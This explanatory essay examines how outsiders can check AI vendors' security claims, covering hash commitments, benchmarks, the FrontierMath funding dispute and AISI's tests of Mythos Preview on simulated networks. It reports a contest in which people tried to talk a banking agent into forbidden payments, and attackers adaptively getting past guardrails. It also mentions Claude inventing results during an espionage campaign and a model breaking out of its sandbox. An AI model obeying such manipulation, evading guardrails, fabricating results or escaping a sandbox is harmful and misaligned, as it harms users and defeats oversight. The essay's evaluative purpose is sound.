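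A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct two files with the same string. Carlini and colleagues used SHA-3 with a 224-bit output, for which finding two matching files by brute force would take around 2^112 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

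Anthropic writes up a flaw and publishes a hash of the write-up, then releases the write-up itself when the secrecy period ends. Anyone can then check whether its hash matches the published one. A match shows that Anthropic had this exact write-up when it published the hash.

A matching hash doesn't show that anything in the file is true. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that the files "could be empty", and a file that carefully describes a nonexistent flaw would also match its hash. Someone still has to read the file and reproduce the flaw. Until Anthropic releases the file, outsiders can only take the company's word for what it contains.

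A commitment's date is only as reliable as the evidence of when its hash appeared. Anthropic now runs a ledger of 7,349 commitments, with dates taken from its own records. The company warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A sceptical reader should therefore rely on the earliest saved copy of the ledger that contains the hash.

A company could also abuse commitments by publishing thousands of hashes and later revealing only the files that turned out well. Anthropic's rules make this harder because the company never removes a hash from the ledger and marks the ones it withdraws. But when it withdraws a finding before release, the ledger shows only the hash and the commitment date, so outsiders can count such cases without learning what went wrong.

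Each file also records Claude's severity rating for the flaw, if one existed when Anthropic computed the hash. Anthropic couldn't quietly change these ratings later to make the model look more accurate. Once enough files are public, outsiders could compare the ratings with the maintainers' and measure how often Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did.

### What the maintainers say

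Maintainers, many of them volunteers, do much of this checking. The best-known complaint comes from Daniel Stenberg, who described the flood of low-quality AI reports as "death by a thousand slops". He created curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. According to AISLE, these reports overwhelmed curl's small team, and the project closed its paid bounty programme in late 2025, after seven years and more than $90,000 in rewards.

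But Stenberg's complaint was about bad reports, and he has praised AI systems that produce good ones. He wrote that "a new breed of analyzer" had emerged, and credited AISLE and similar tools with several hundred bug fixes. The curl project now uses AISLE's system on its own code.

Stenberg was much less impressed with Mythos Preview and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing". According to Fort, who has a stake in the story, Stenberg received a Mythos scan of curl that listed five "confirmed" flaws. His team judged one to be a real, low-severity flaw, one an ordinary bug and three false alarms.

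Five reports are too few to establish an error rate. They also came from unusually well-checked code, where precision is lower because real flaws are scarce. But the case shows that people who know a program well may apply a stricter standard than a vendor uses to label a flaw "confirmed". It also gives a rare indication of what a scan might have missed. AISLE's list includes 18 CVEs in curl for October alone, although some of the affected code may be newer than the Mythos scan.

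OpenSSL's experience seems to have been better. The project fixed twelve flaws in January 2026, all of them found by AISLE, and TechRadar reported praise for the quality of AISLE's reports. The security writer Bruce Schneier also endorsed AISLE's account in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, on his blog Schneier on Security. His endorsement is weaker verification than OpenSSL's decision to fix the flaws, because he commented on the results rather than checking them.

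Opinions at the CVE Program's forum in July were mixed but mostly weary. Participants reported many more duplicates and false alarms. Several said that obviously bad reports were disappearing and that wrong reports now look professional, so they take longer to reject. Stig Palmquist, who represented a Perl software archive, said that AI-written reports are so long that even the genuine ones are harder to assess. Others said that the reports had improved, with better demonstrations of the flaw, and that AI helped them reproduce problems and draft notices.

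Researchers were generally more positive about automation than open-source maintainers, who tended to say it had saved them little work. People who attend such a forum may not be typical, and the organisers called their poll a trial run. But the difference makes sense, because maintainers have to check the findings that researchers get credit for.

Anthropic's figures show how the work of checking reports can shift from hired reviewers to maintainers. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that contractors checked every report before it went to a maintainer, and that Anthropic might eventually have to relax this rule. By November, 63% of its reports had gone to maintainers without an independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and waiting for reviewers would leave real flaws unfixed for longer. But if those 3,225 reports had the same error rate as the reviewed findings,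 maintainers would have to identify nearly 190 false alarms among them, and the true number could well be higher.

Several people at the forum suggested that vendors do more of this work themselves. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, wanted reports to include a demonstration of the flaw, tests and, where possible, a proposed fix. This would also improve the evidence, because maintainers can run a test much faster than they can evaluate an argument.

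### Claims that outsiders can't check

All of these methods need something that an outsider can examine. Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign gave outsiders very little to examine. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It also said that the AI had carried out 80–90% of the work.

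The report named no victims. Security researchers complained that it also lacked *indicators of compromise* (traces such as internet addresses and file hashes that defenders can search for in their own records). Without these, other companies couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them, and nobody could compare the campaign with what was already known about Chinese hacking groups.

The complaint is justified. The 80–90% figure, the report's most striking claim, depends entirely on Anthropic's logs and on how Anthropic divided the work into parts. A victim could confirm the break-in but not the figure, because a hacked server doesn't record whether a person or an AI model chose each command.

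There is also a decent defence of publishing the report. As Forrester argued, only the companies that run the models can see this kind of misuse, so the alternative to an uncheckable report may be no report at all. Naming victims could harm them, and publishing the attackers' prompts could help others copy the attack. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had sometimes invented results during the campaign, and a company would not make that up to flatter its product. But these reasons don't apply equally to every missing detail, since security companies routinely publish attackers' internet addresses without naming the victims.

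Critics made a similar complaint about Mythos Preview in April. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, flyingpenguin objected that the model's 244-page safety document didn't include a list of CVEs, a severity breakdown or a false-alarm rate. Anthropic has since published much of this on its dashboard, as maintainers fixed the flaws and the secrecy periods ended. Evidence about an espionage campaign has no equivalent release process and can stay private indefinitely, so readers still have to trust Anthropic about how much of the work the AI did.

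## Publishing the dataset and the run records

A maintainer who accepts one of Harrow's reports confirms that one flaw exists. To check Harrow's success rate, an outsider needs the material behind the number. Harrow could publish any of the following:

- The test items, which are the 100 programs in the exact versions that Harrow scanned. A rival could run its own scanner on them, and a sceptic could look for kinds of software that Harrow left out.
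- The answer key, which is the list of 200 known flaws. An outsider needs it to calculate precision and recall, and can also look for gaps in it, since a gap turns a correct report into a false alarm.
- The harness. With this, an outsider could repeat the whole test, if they can pay for the model time and the models are still on sale.
- The raw runs, meaning the logs of all 1,000 attempts, including the failures. An outsider could recount the successes or apply a stricter success check without paying for the attempts again.
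- The analysis code, which turns the logs into the published figures. Anyone who reads it can see which attempts Harrow excluded and how it averaged the rest.

If a company publishes only a table of results and the code that adds it up, outsiders can check little more than the arithmetic. Even with a full release, they can't see attempts that Harrow deleted. If its staff made 2,500 attempts and deleted 1,500 failures, the other 1,000 logs would look normal.

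### HoF-Bench

AISLE released most of this material in July 2026, with a benchmark made from its own discoveries. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 of the 287 CVEs then on AISLE's public list, drawn from eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The authors, who all worked for AISLE or had ties to it, gave ten small or inexpensive AI models the code from before the fixes and asked them to find the flaws.

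A larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, compared the reports with the answer key without being shown which model had written each one. It gave full credit only to reports that identified the right code, the underlying mistake, what an attacker would need and what the attack would do. Each of the ten models went through the 95 flaws four times with a short AI-written briefing about the code and four times without one, for a total of 95 × 10 × 2 × 4 = 7,600 runs.

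OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did best, finding 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) over four passes. Each model found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes than in one. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed the same flaw in at least one other pass.

Mixing models also helped. One pass from each of four models found about 68 flaws on average, slightly more than four passes of Luna. Twelve passes split across three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, compared with 65 flaws for $128 using Luna.

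A vendor that ran its own scanner four times and a rival's only once could find a dozen or more extra flaws with its own scanner just because of the additional runs.

The benchmark is a much weaker guide to how many flaws a scanner would find in practice, because it contains only flaws that AISLE's system had already found. If the eight projects contained another 95 flaws that both AISLE's system and the similarly designed test scanner had missed, the test scanner's true recall would be 34% rather than 68%. A rival that found only those other flaws would score zero on the benchmark.

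For each task, the scanner also received a list of one to seven files to examine. The list always included the main faulty file, and the median total length was 911 lines of code. Semgrep's tests of Fort's claims suggested that finding the right file in a large project is much of the work.

Finally, the benchmark measures only recall. Every task contains a flaw, so a scanner never has to recognise safe code. The models produced three to four distinct findings for each listed flaw they found, and nobody checked the findings that didn't match a listed flaw. Precision could therefore be anywhere between roughly 25–30%, if all of those were wrong, and 100%, if all were real.

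Simecek and colleagues disclosed all of this, and their release lets outsiders test some of their other choices. For example, the judge and the winning model both come from OpenAI, and no person has audited the judge's verdicts. A sceptic could have a human expert or another company's model rescore the stored findings. Rescoring can be cheap. The authors spent about $4 judging 645 stored findings that their full filter had rejected, and found that 70 were correct.

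But rescoring can't add the flaws that AISLE's system missed. Including those would require a different test set, perhaps built from flaws credited to other companies. Simecek and colleagues suggested comparing their selection with the Berkeley count of AI-discovered flaws, and rightly told readers to "treat HoF-Bench as a vendor-constructed benchmark". It is reasonable for comparing scanners on the kind of flaw AISLE finds, or for studying the effect of repeated passes, but poor for estimating what share of all flaws a cheap model can find.

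The authors also concluded that finding flaws is "a systems problem, not a single model call", which is AISLE's usual argument for its product. Their figures support this only in part, because all ten models ran in the same system. With the briefing, the best model found 65 flaws and the worst found 38, while removing the briefing changed no model's total by more than six. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the briefing, although repeated passes, another part of the system, clearly helped.

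However, the results are somewhat inconvenient for AISLE. If a deliberately simple scanner can recover 70 of the company's discoveries for $66, even when given the file names, a customer might reasonably ask what the commercial product adds.

### Snyk tests its own scanner

Snyk sells Snyk Code, which searches source code for flaws using fixed rules rather than a language model. In October 2026 five Snyk employees compared it with several AI tools on VulnBench 2.0, a benchmark of 108 flaws in 20 open-source web applications (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*). VulnBench 2.0 replaced an earlier version that had used Snyk Code's own findings as the answer key.

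Snyk Code found 89 of the flaws, and the best AI tool, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, found 85. Snyk Code found 16 that Claude Code missed, and Claude Code found 12 that Snyk Code missed, a difference that chance could easily produce. Together they found 101. The authors concluded that neither tool was sufficient alone. That conclusion benefits Snyk, because its customers might otherwise replace Snyk Code with an AI agent.

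They also published a result unfavorable to Snyk. Claude Code's security command has built-in instructions to ignore one type of flaw and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. When the authors replaced the command with their own prompt, the same model found 93 of 105 flaws, while Snyk Code found 87. These counts exclude one application whose run failed. The authors did this run about a month after the others and kept it out of the main ranking. That is defensible, but the abstract mentions the run and omits that the model found more flaws than Snyk Code.

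Five of the 20 applications had previously appeared in Snyk's product demonstrations, and Snyk employees had written four of them. This looks bad, but readers can use the published data to compare the tools without those five. In the other 15 applications, Snyk Code found 74 of 87 flaws and Claude Code found 72, so the five don't explain Snyk Code's narrow lead.

The scoring rule had a much bigger effect on another competitor, OpenAI's Codex Security, running GPT-5.6 Sol. For most flaws, a tool had to identify both where the attacker's data entered and where it did damage, each to within two lines. Codex Security scored only 34 because it often pointed to the top of the faulty function. Allowing ten lines instead of two would raise its score to 71 and leave Snyk Code's unchanged. The strict rule is reasonable because developers want the exact line, but a reader who saw only the 34 might think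 Codex Security had missed most of the flaws.

The authors kept every tool's output, so they could rescore the whole study under 20 other scoring rules. Snyk Code and Claude Code running Opus 5 remained the top two under all 20, and Snyk Code came first under 18. Readers can download the outputs and apply other rules.

Tal and colleagues used AI models, including the GPT-5.6 models they later tested, to plant some of the flaws, and a model may recognise its own style of mistake. Some of the instructions for planting flaws contained examples from a Snyk database, which might have helped Snyk Code. Tal and colleagues acknowledged both problems, but they didn't record which flaws came from which model or instructions, so nobody can measure the effects, even with the released data.

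The answer key was also incomplete. The AI tools reported at least seven real flaws that were neither in the key nor among Snyk Code's findings. The authors confirmed all seven by attacking the running applications and did not change the main scores.

### APort Vault and pre-registration

APort Technologies makes software that checks each payment an AI agent requests against a written policy. In 2026 it ran a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into sending money to recipients it wasn't supposed to pay. The agent moved no real money. In *APort Vault* (2026), Uchibeke, the company's founder, replayed 4,371 of these attacks against 14 models, with and without APort's software. He designed, ran and analysed the study himself.

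In the three parts of the contest that allowed some recipients and banned others, the agents made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 tests without the software and in none of 69,297 tests with it. The result strongly favoured the sponsor, but it was also almost inevitable, because the software blocks payments to recipients who aren't on an approved list, and those were the payments the study counted. The zero therefore shows that the software worked as designed. Uchibeke made much the same point, describing the zero as a property of a correctly configured check.

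A customer would also want to know whether APort's software is better than the alternatives, but the study didn't compare it with another product or with an ordinary list of approved recipients built into the bank's own payment system. Such a list should also score zero. The study also didn't test honest customers, so it can't show how often the software would block a legitimate payment.

Uchibeke's study was pre-registered, a safeguard that many vendor studies lack. *Pre-registering* a study means writing down its questions, measures and planned analysis before seeing the results, preferably in a place where the researchers can't quietly change them. If Harrow had pre-registered its success rate per attempt, readers would notice if it switched to the more flattering rate per program.

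Without the pre-registration, readers wouldn't have known that part of Uchibeke's study was missing. He had planned for people to label about 300 tests to find out how accurate the AI judges were. He didn't finish this work, and said so. The main result doesn't depend on it, because he counted the payments from the agents' records rather than relying on the judges.

He also released all 225,964 completed tests, along with the policies and the scoring code. Outsiders can use these to recount the 140 and the zero. They can't repeat the experiment exactly, because he withheld the contest software and the instructions for the AI judges. He also withheld the transcripts for one model, GLM-5.3, because of its developer's terms. He lists how often the two AI judges agreed among the claims that readers can check from the public data, but he says elsewhere that calculating this requires private records.

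Detailed records also help readers avoid overestimating the size of a study. The 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions behind these tests, and 67 came from a single session. So 69,297 tests without a failure are much weaker evidence than 69,297 independent attacks would be. If each test were independent, the upper limit on the true failure rate under the 3/n rule would be about 0.004%. Uchibeke more cautiously counted each session once, which raises the limit to 3/790, or 0.38%.

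### Borrowing someone else's test

A vendor can give up control of the questions by using a test that other people wrote. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) used two outside benchmarks to test a manual of security requirements that he had designed and a server that lets AI coding agents consult it. The manual and server are free to use, so his stake is less direct than Snyk's, though he still has an interest in showing that they work. He finished the tested versions in June 2026, before he had any contact with either benchmark.

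The manual seemed to make code more secure. On the DualGauge benchmark, the number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46 out of 59. On BaxBench, which attacks finished web applications, the share of working applications that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86% in the main run.

However, Farinha had chosen a different main measure in advance, the number of programs that were both secure and working. On DualGauge this rose from 12 to 18, which chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.109). On BaxBench it rose from 17 to 18 out of 28 in the main run and fell slightly in two other runs.

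The BaxBench figures show why the choice of measure matters. Without the manual, 26 applications worked and 17 of those were secure. With it, 21 worked and 18 of those were secure. The number of secure, working applications rose by only one, so the share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% to 86% mostly because fewer applications worked.

Farinha argued that many of the failures were signs of stricter security. For example, some applications required passwords of at least eight characters, so they rejected the five-character password that BaxBench used in its tests. This is a fair complaint about the benchmark, but he classified the failures himself after seeing the results, and another reviewer might have excused fewer of them.

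The study therefore had mixed results for its author. The abstract puts the security gains first but also states that the main measure didn't improve significantly. Farinha recorded his plan in his own code repository, and no outside body holds a copy, so readers have to trust him somewhat more than they would if he had used a public registry.

A vendor that uses someone else's test still has decisions to make. Because of a defect in DualGauge's software, 22 of the 59 programs written with the manual did not start. Farinha repaired the defect and ran those programs again. Before the repair, 11 programs written with the manual were both secure and working, compared with 12 written without it. The repair put the programs written with the manual ahead. He had good reason to make it, since the defect was in the test rather than the programs, and he disclosed the earlier figures so readers can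 judge the change for themselves.

Uchibeke built a test around what his company's product does and got a perfect score, while Farinha used other people's tests and missed his main target. Two studies can't establish a pattern, but one would expect these results if control over the questions affects the outcome.

### Public questions

Publishing a test makes it easier to check but also makes contamination more likely. TrendAI, for instance, developed its system over 60 rounds on CyberGym's public tasks. HoF-Bench has the same weakness, because descriptions of its 95 flaws were already public, and Simecek and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen them.

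In 2026, OpenAI published audits criticizing two popular coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In February it reported that leading models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems during training. It also examined 138 problems and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It had picked problems that models often failed, so the percentage for the whole benchmark could be much lower.

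OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so it has a stake in which tests people trust. But anyone can check its claims about faulty tests by downloading a problem, writing a correct solution and seeing whether the test rejects it. Publishing the problems also let OpenAI find the errors, though it exposed the answers to models. OpenAI's claim about training is harder to check because developers rarely publish their training data.

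Benchmark authors have a few ways to limit the damage. Uchibeke put a distinctive string of characters in his dataset, and if a model ever reproduces it, the model probably trained on the data. This doesn't prevent contamination, and a model could learn from the data without ever repeating the string.

### Private questions

Keeping the questions secret makes contamination much less likely, but readers then have to trust whoever holds them. The business benchmark IBIB has 128 private tasks. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) includes the procedure, file formats and some invented sample tasks, but concedes that a private collection is "unfalsifiable by the reader". The paper uses a hash to show that nobody has changed the tasks or answers since a given version, but the hash can't show that the tasks, which Iterate.ai built while testing its own systems, were fair to begin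 with.

Stenstrom and colleagues had also kept a held-out set of tasks, controlled by an Iterate.ai employee, but they used all of it for the published ranking. They now have no unseen tasks left to confirm their finding that four of the seven groups of tasks had become too easy to separate the leading systems. They disclosed this and said they would need a new held-out set before they could finalise the benchmark.

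Security researchers sometimes have a better reason for secrecy, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems were better at attacking or repairing software in five private environments, some of which contained real flaws that nobody had yet fixed. The systems scored higher at repair in two environments and at attack in three.

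The researchers published anonymised scores and the code that analyses them, so an outsider can recalculate every table of results. But the programs, attacks, repairs and detailed scoring rules remain private. In one experiment, AI attackers and defenders took turns, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. A win could mean that the attacker broke in or that the defender's repair broke the program. The researchers had reviewed only five rounds in enough detail to tell which had happened, and an outsider can't work out from the published data how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks.

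Heldt and colleagues also invited other researchers to apply for controlled access to the environments and offered to help them reproduce the study in full. This is a sensible compromise because it lets a few qualified people check the work without putting the answers online, although the authors decide who gets access. They pointed out that secrecy doesn't guarantee a clean test, because a model could have learned about a flaw from a source they don't know about.

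### FrontierMath

A company that pays for a private test may see questions that its competitors can't. This happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models scored below 2%. In December, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). Around the same time, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

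Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see nearly all of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Without that permission, rival developers couldn't study the same problems.

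Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. It then disclosed the funding but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. It explained this in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying.

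The contract only partly explains this silence. It had always allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them didn't know. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to publish that information.

In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's associate director Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Outsiders can't easily check a verbal agreement, and even without training on the problems, a developer could use them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI said that it hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

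There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed the company had reported its score accurately, according to The Decoder. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a held-out set, which it was still developing. So nobody outside OpenAI could properly check the result when the company announced it.

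The planned held-out set was also weaker than Besiroglu's description of it as "unseen-by-OpenAI" suggested. Epoch AI said in a fuller statement that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without their solutions. Someone who has the problems can still hire mathematicians to solve them, or practise on similar ones.

Epoch AI later adopted a stronger arrangement for its hardest problems, withholding both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48. GPT-6 Astra recently scored 98%, which means it missed at most one problem. If that score covers the held-out problems, Astra solved at least 19 of the 20, so there would be little room for a suspicious gap between its results on those and on the problems OpenAI could see.

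Epoch AI's newer FrontierMath Erdős benchmark avoids the problem in another way. It launched with problems that had no known solutions, so there was no answer key for a sponsor to see. A security company can do something similar by searching current software for unknown flaws, but it can't calculate its scanner's recall because nobody knows how many flaws there are to find.

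## Retesting by an outside organisation

Even if Harrow published all the logs and code behind its 40 exploits, outsiders would still be examining a test that Harrow designed. An outside organisation that runs its own test can choose the targets, the budget and the success check.

### Repeating a test and building a new one

Suppose an outside laboratory runs Harrow's pipeline on the same 100 programs and exploits 38 of them. This is good evidence that Harrow reported its result honestly and didn't get lucky. But the retest alone wouldn't show whether Harrow picked easy programs or used a success check that accepts fake exploits, because the laboratory would be using the same programs and the same check.

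The laboratory could instead pick its own 100 programs and plant its own secrets in them. If the scanner exploits only 15, Harrow's figure of 40 may still be correct for Harrow's programs, but it is a poor guide to what a customer should expect.

A new test is more informative when its result agrees with the vendor's than when it doesn't. If the laboratory ran only the new test and got 15, Harrow could reply that the laboratory had set up the scanner badly. The laboratory can answer this if it has also run the scanner on Harrow's programs. A score of 38 on Harrow's programs and 15 on the laboratory's, with the same settings, suggests that the choice of programs explains most of the difference.

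### The UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was one of the few outside organisations able to test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It used its own tests rather than repeating Anthropic's search for flaws.

The hardest test that Claude Mythos Preview passed was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. No model had done this before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

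AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. This checkpoint took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, where the earlier version had got stuck, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and chance could easily produce the difference between three and six (p = 0.37). The newer version did better on both networks, but the results can't show how much better it is. They also show that a retest can go out of date without a new product launch, so a vendor that cites one should say which version the outside organisation tested.

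AISI's results support part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic had compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier model. AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten attempts each with the same token limit, so its comparison is decent evidence that Mythos Preview was also ahead of a leading competitor at this kind of attack. But OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, soon matched the first version of Mythos Preview, with 3 completions in 10 attempts.

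The comparison is also relevant to AISLE's argument that the system matters more than the model. With the same token limit, the choice of model made a difference of at least six steps. But AISLE's argument was mostly about finding flaws in source code, which AISI's network did not test.

Several of Anthropic's claims remained untested. AISI did not check the thousands of unknown flaws that Anthropic said the model had found in real software, and it did not repeat Anthropic's Firefox experiment. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get.

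AISI therefore said that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". That may have been true, but AISI hadn't tested any hardened networks.

AISI also keeps a set of shorter hacking tasks, some of which had become too easy to measure Mythos Preview properly. The model solved the six longest every time, even with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens each. Once a model reaches the top of an outside test's scale, the test can't measure how much more the model could do.

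AISI chose the targets, the budget and the success check, but it depended on Anthropic for access to the model. It tested the first version before deployment and then "received access" to the newer one. Its two posts don't give the terms of this access, such as whether Anthropic could comment on a draft. Other outsiders, including SuperIntel, had no access of this kind. A developer that can choose its testers has considerable influence over what the public learns, even if it never interferes with a test.

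Outside testing before a release seems to have continued since then. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The main figure for the model's skill at finding flaws, 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, came from Anthropic's own benchmark. Anthropic also cited an unnamed security firm, which reported that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. This is technically an outside test, but readers cannot ask an unnamed firm how it chose the software or set up the other models.

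### Guardrails under attack

Vendors and outsiders can get very different results when they test a defence. Many AI applications use *guardrails*, usually AI models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block anything harmful. Some vendors promise that their guardrails catch 99% of attacks.

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff compares self-reported figures like this with the results of a study he worked on. In that study, people and software attacked guardrails and other defences, changing their approach as they learned what each defence blocked. He reports a "massive difference" between the robustness the developers had claimed and what the attackers found.

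His explanation is that developers usually test a guardrail on a fixed list of attacks, which other people wrote to fool other models. A real attacker who fails will try something else. With 100 tries, the attacker would probably get past even a guardrail that truly stops 99% of attempts.

Schulhoff wrote the study with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his description fits the 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*. The study covered other defences as well as guardrails, so it isn't a survey of the products on sale. A vendor could also fairly say that a guardrail might deter casual attackers even if determined experts can get past it. Schulhoff disagrees because people in his live contests kept trying until they succeeded, but people who enter hacking contests are probably more persistent than most.

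The people behind this retest also have commercial interests. Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, which organises attacks on AI systems by large numbers of people, and his team sells courses, advice and private *red-teaming* (attacking a client's system, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses). He dismisses the automated red-teaming that rivals sell, recommends hiring or training an expert, and links to his own course. His co-authors' employers might benefit if customers relied on a model's built-in protections instead of buying a guardrail from another company.

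However, Schulhoff says that every current model can be tricked, which is unflattering to the developers. He also tells most companies that red-teaming a model is pointless, although he could probably sell them that service. His interests are a reason to check the comparison, but a vendor that doubts the comparison can let outsiders attack its guardrail and publish the results.

### Who pays, who can leave and who can object

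The makers of conventional security software have been arguing with outside testers for much longer. In February 2017 one of them, CrowdStrike, asked a US federal court to stop the testing company NSS Labs from publishing the results of a group test, but the court refused. Naked Security (2017), a news site run by the security company Sophos, describes the case and a dispute over tests of Cylance's software.

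Cylance had long criticised two testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas. It commissioned a comparison from a third, AV-TEST, and gave the results to a journalist just before a major security conference. If a vendor can commission several tests and withhold the bad results, the published results will mislead as a whole, even if each one is accurate.

Sophos competes with both companies, so it was not a neutral observer. Its chief technology officer, Joe Levy, advised vendors to think carefully before threatening to sue laboratories, and advised laboratories to consider how commissioned reports affect their reputation for objectivity.

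The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), the industry body for such tests, responded with a statement supporting a laboratory's right to test any available product. But it called tests unfair if vendors had no chance to comment on the approach or confirm that the laboratory had configured their product correctly. It also objected to comparisons in which a laboratory switches off some of a product's features.

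This is similar to the remedy Heres and colleagues proposed for drug trials, where a company could ask its rival to recommend the dose. It addresses honest laboratories' mistakes, which can otherwise ruin a decent product's score. But vendors may gradually take over the test. Lawrence Walsh, who runs a business strategy firm, complained that another laboratory, ICSA Labs, used to let vendors shape the standards so they could avoid "truly horrific results".

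Vendors can also avoid a bad result by not taking part in a test. For years the best-known outside test of business security software came from MITRE, the non-profit whose list of dangerous flaws the Berkeley count uses. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 30 vendors took part in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced that they were withdrawing from the 2025 round.

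A vendor may leave because it expects to do badly, because the test takes too much of its engineers' time, or because it thinks the test is poor. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that his team might have made the 2025 test too hard. A buyer can't tell how the missing products would have done, so a vendor that comes first among 11 might have come tenth among 30.

In September 2026 the British testing company SE Labs announced a rival programme called PIVOT. SE Labs staff imitate known criminal and state-sponsored groups and follow each attack from start to finish, so they can distinguish a product that stops an attack early from one that notices it but lets it continue. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined. All of them have taken part in MITRE's test.

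SE Labs plans to publish the results in January 2027. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before then, which is a safeguard because they can disagree with SE Labs' interpretation. The vendors will learn about gaps in their products before the public does. That helps them protect their customers, and it needn't bias the results as long as nobody can withdraw after seeing them. Buyers should therefore check in January whether the report includes every company that joined, and who paid for the testing.

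A laboratory that pays for its own tests avoids some of these problems. In March 2026 SecureIQLab (2026) announced a test of up to 20 AI firewalls, which are similar to guardrails, and said it would fund the work entirely itself. The plan has 24 scenarios that check whether a product stops harmful material and eight that check whether it wrongly blocks harmless material. Vendors could dispute their results from 22 June, and SecureIQLab aimed to publish before that summer's Black Hat USA security conference.

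The plan is sensible, but it isn't evidence that any firewall works or fails. Testing laboratories, like vendors, have something to promote. SecureIQLab called the plan the first independent method for checking such products and said that vendors' claims had until then "rested on self-reported testing", but Schulhoff and his colleagues had already tested guardrails they hadn't made.

The company under review can stop publication. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. This is reassuring about the published review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, the public might never have known it existed. METR expects different terms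 in future.

CrowdStrike had to ask a court for this kind of power, and the court refused. Access probably explains the difference, since NSS Labs was testing a commercial product, while METR was reviewing an internal document that only Anthropic could provide.

Some vendors want more outside testing. In *The times, they are a-changing*, Liles (2026) argued on behalf of Cisco, which sells security products, that independent tests should run continuously because AI is changing attacks too quickly for occasional ones. He acknowledged that researchers still have to establish what such testing would cost to sustain. Vendors are the obvious candidates to pay that cost each year.

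### Irregular's faulty test environment

Irregular counts as a third-party evaluator because it doesn't make the AI models it tests, but it also has investors and customers. *AI Security Priorities* discloses the financial interest of Irregular's staff. According to ComplexDiscovery, the company raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

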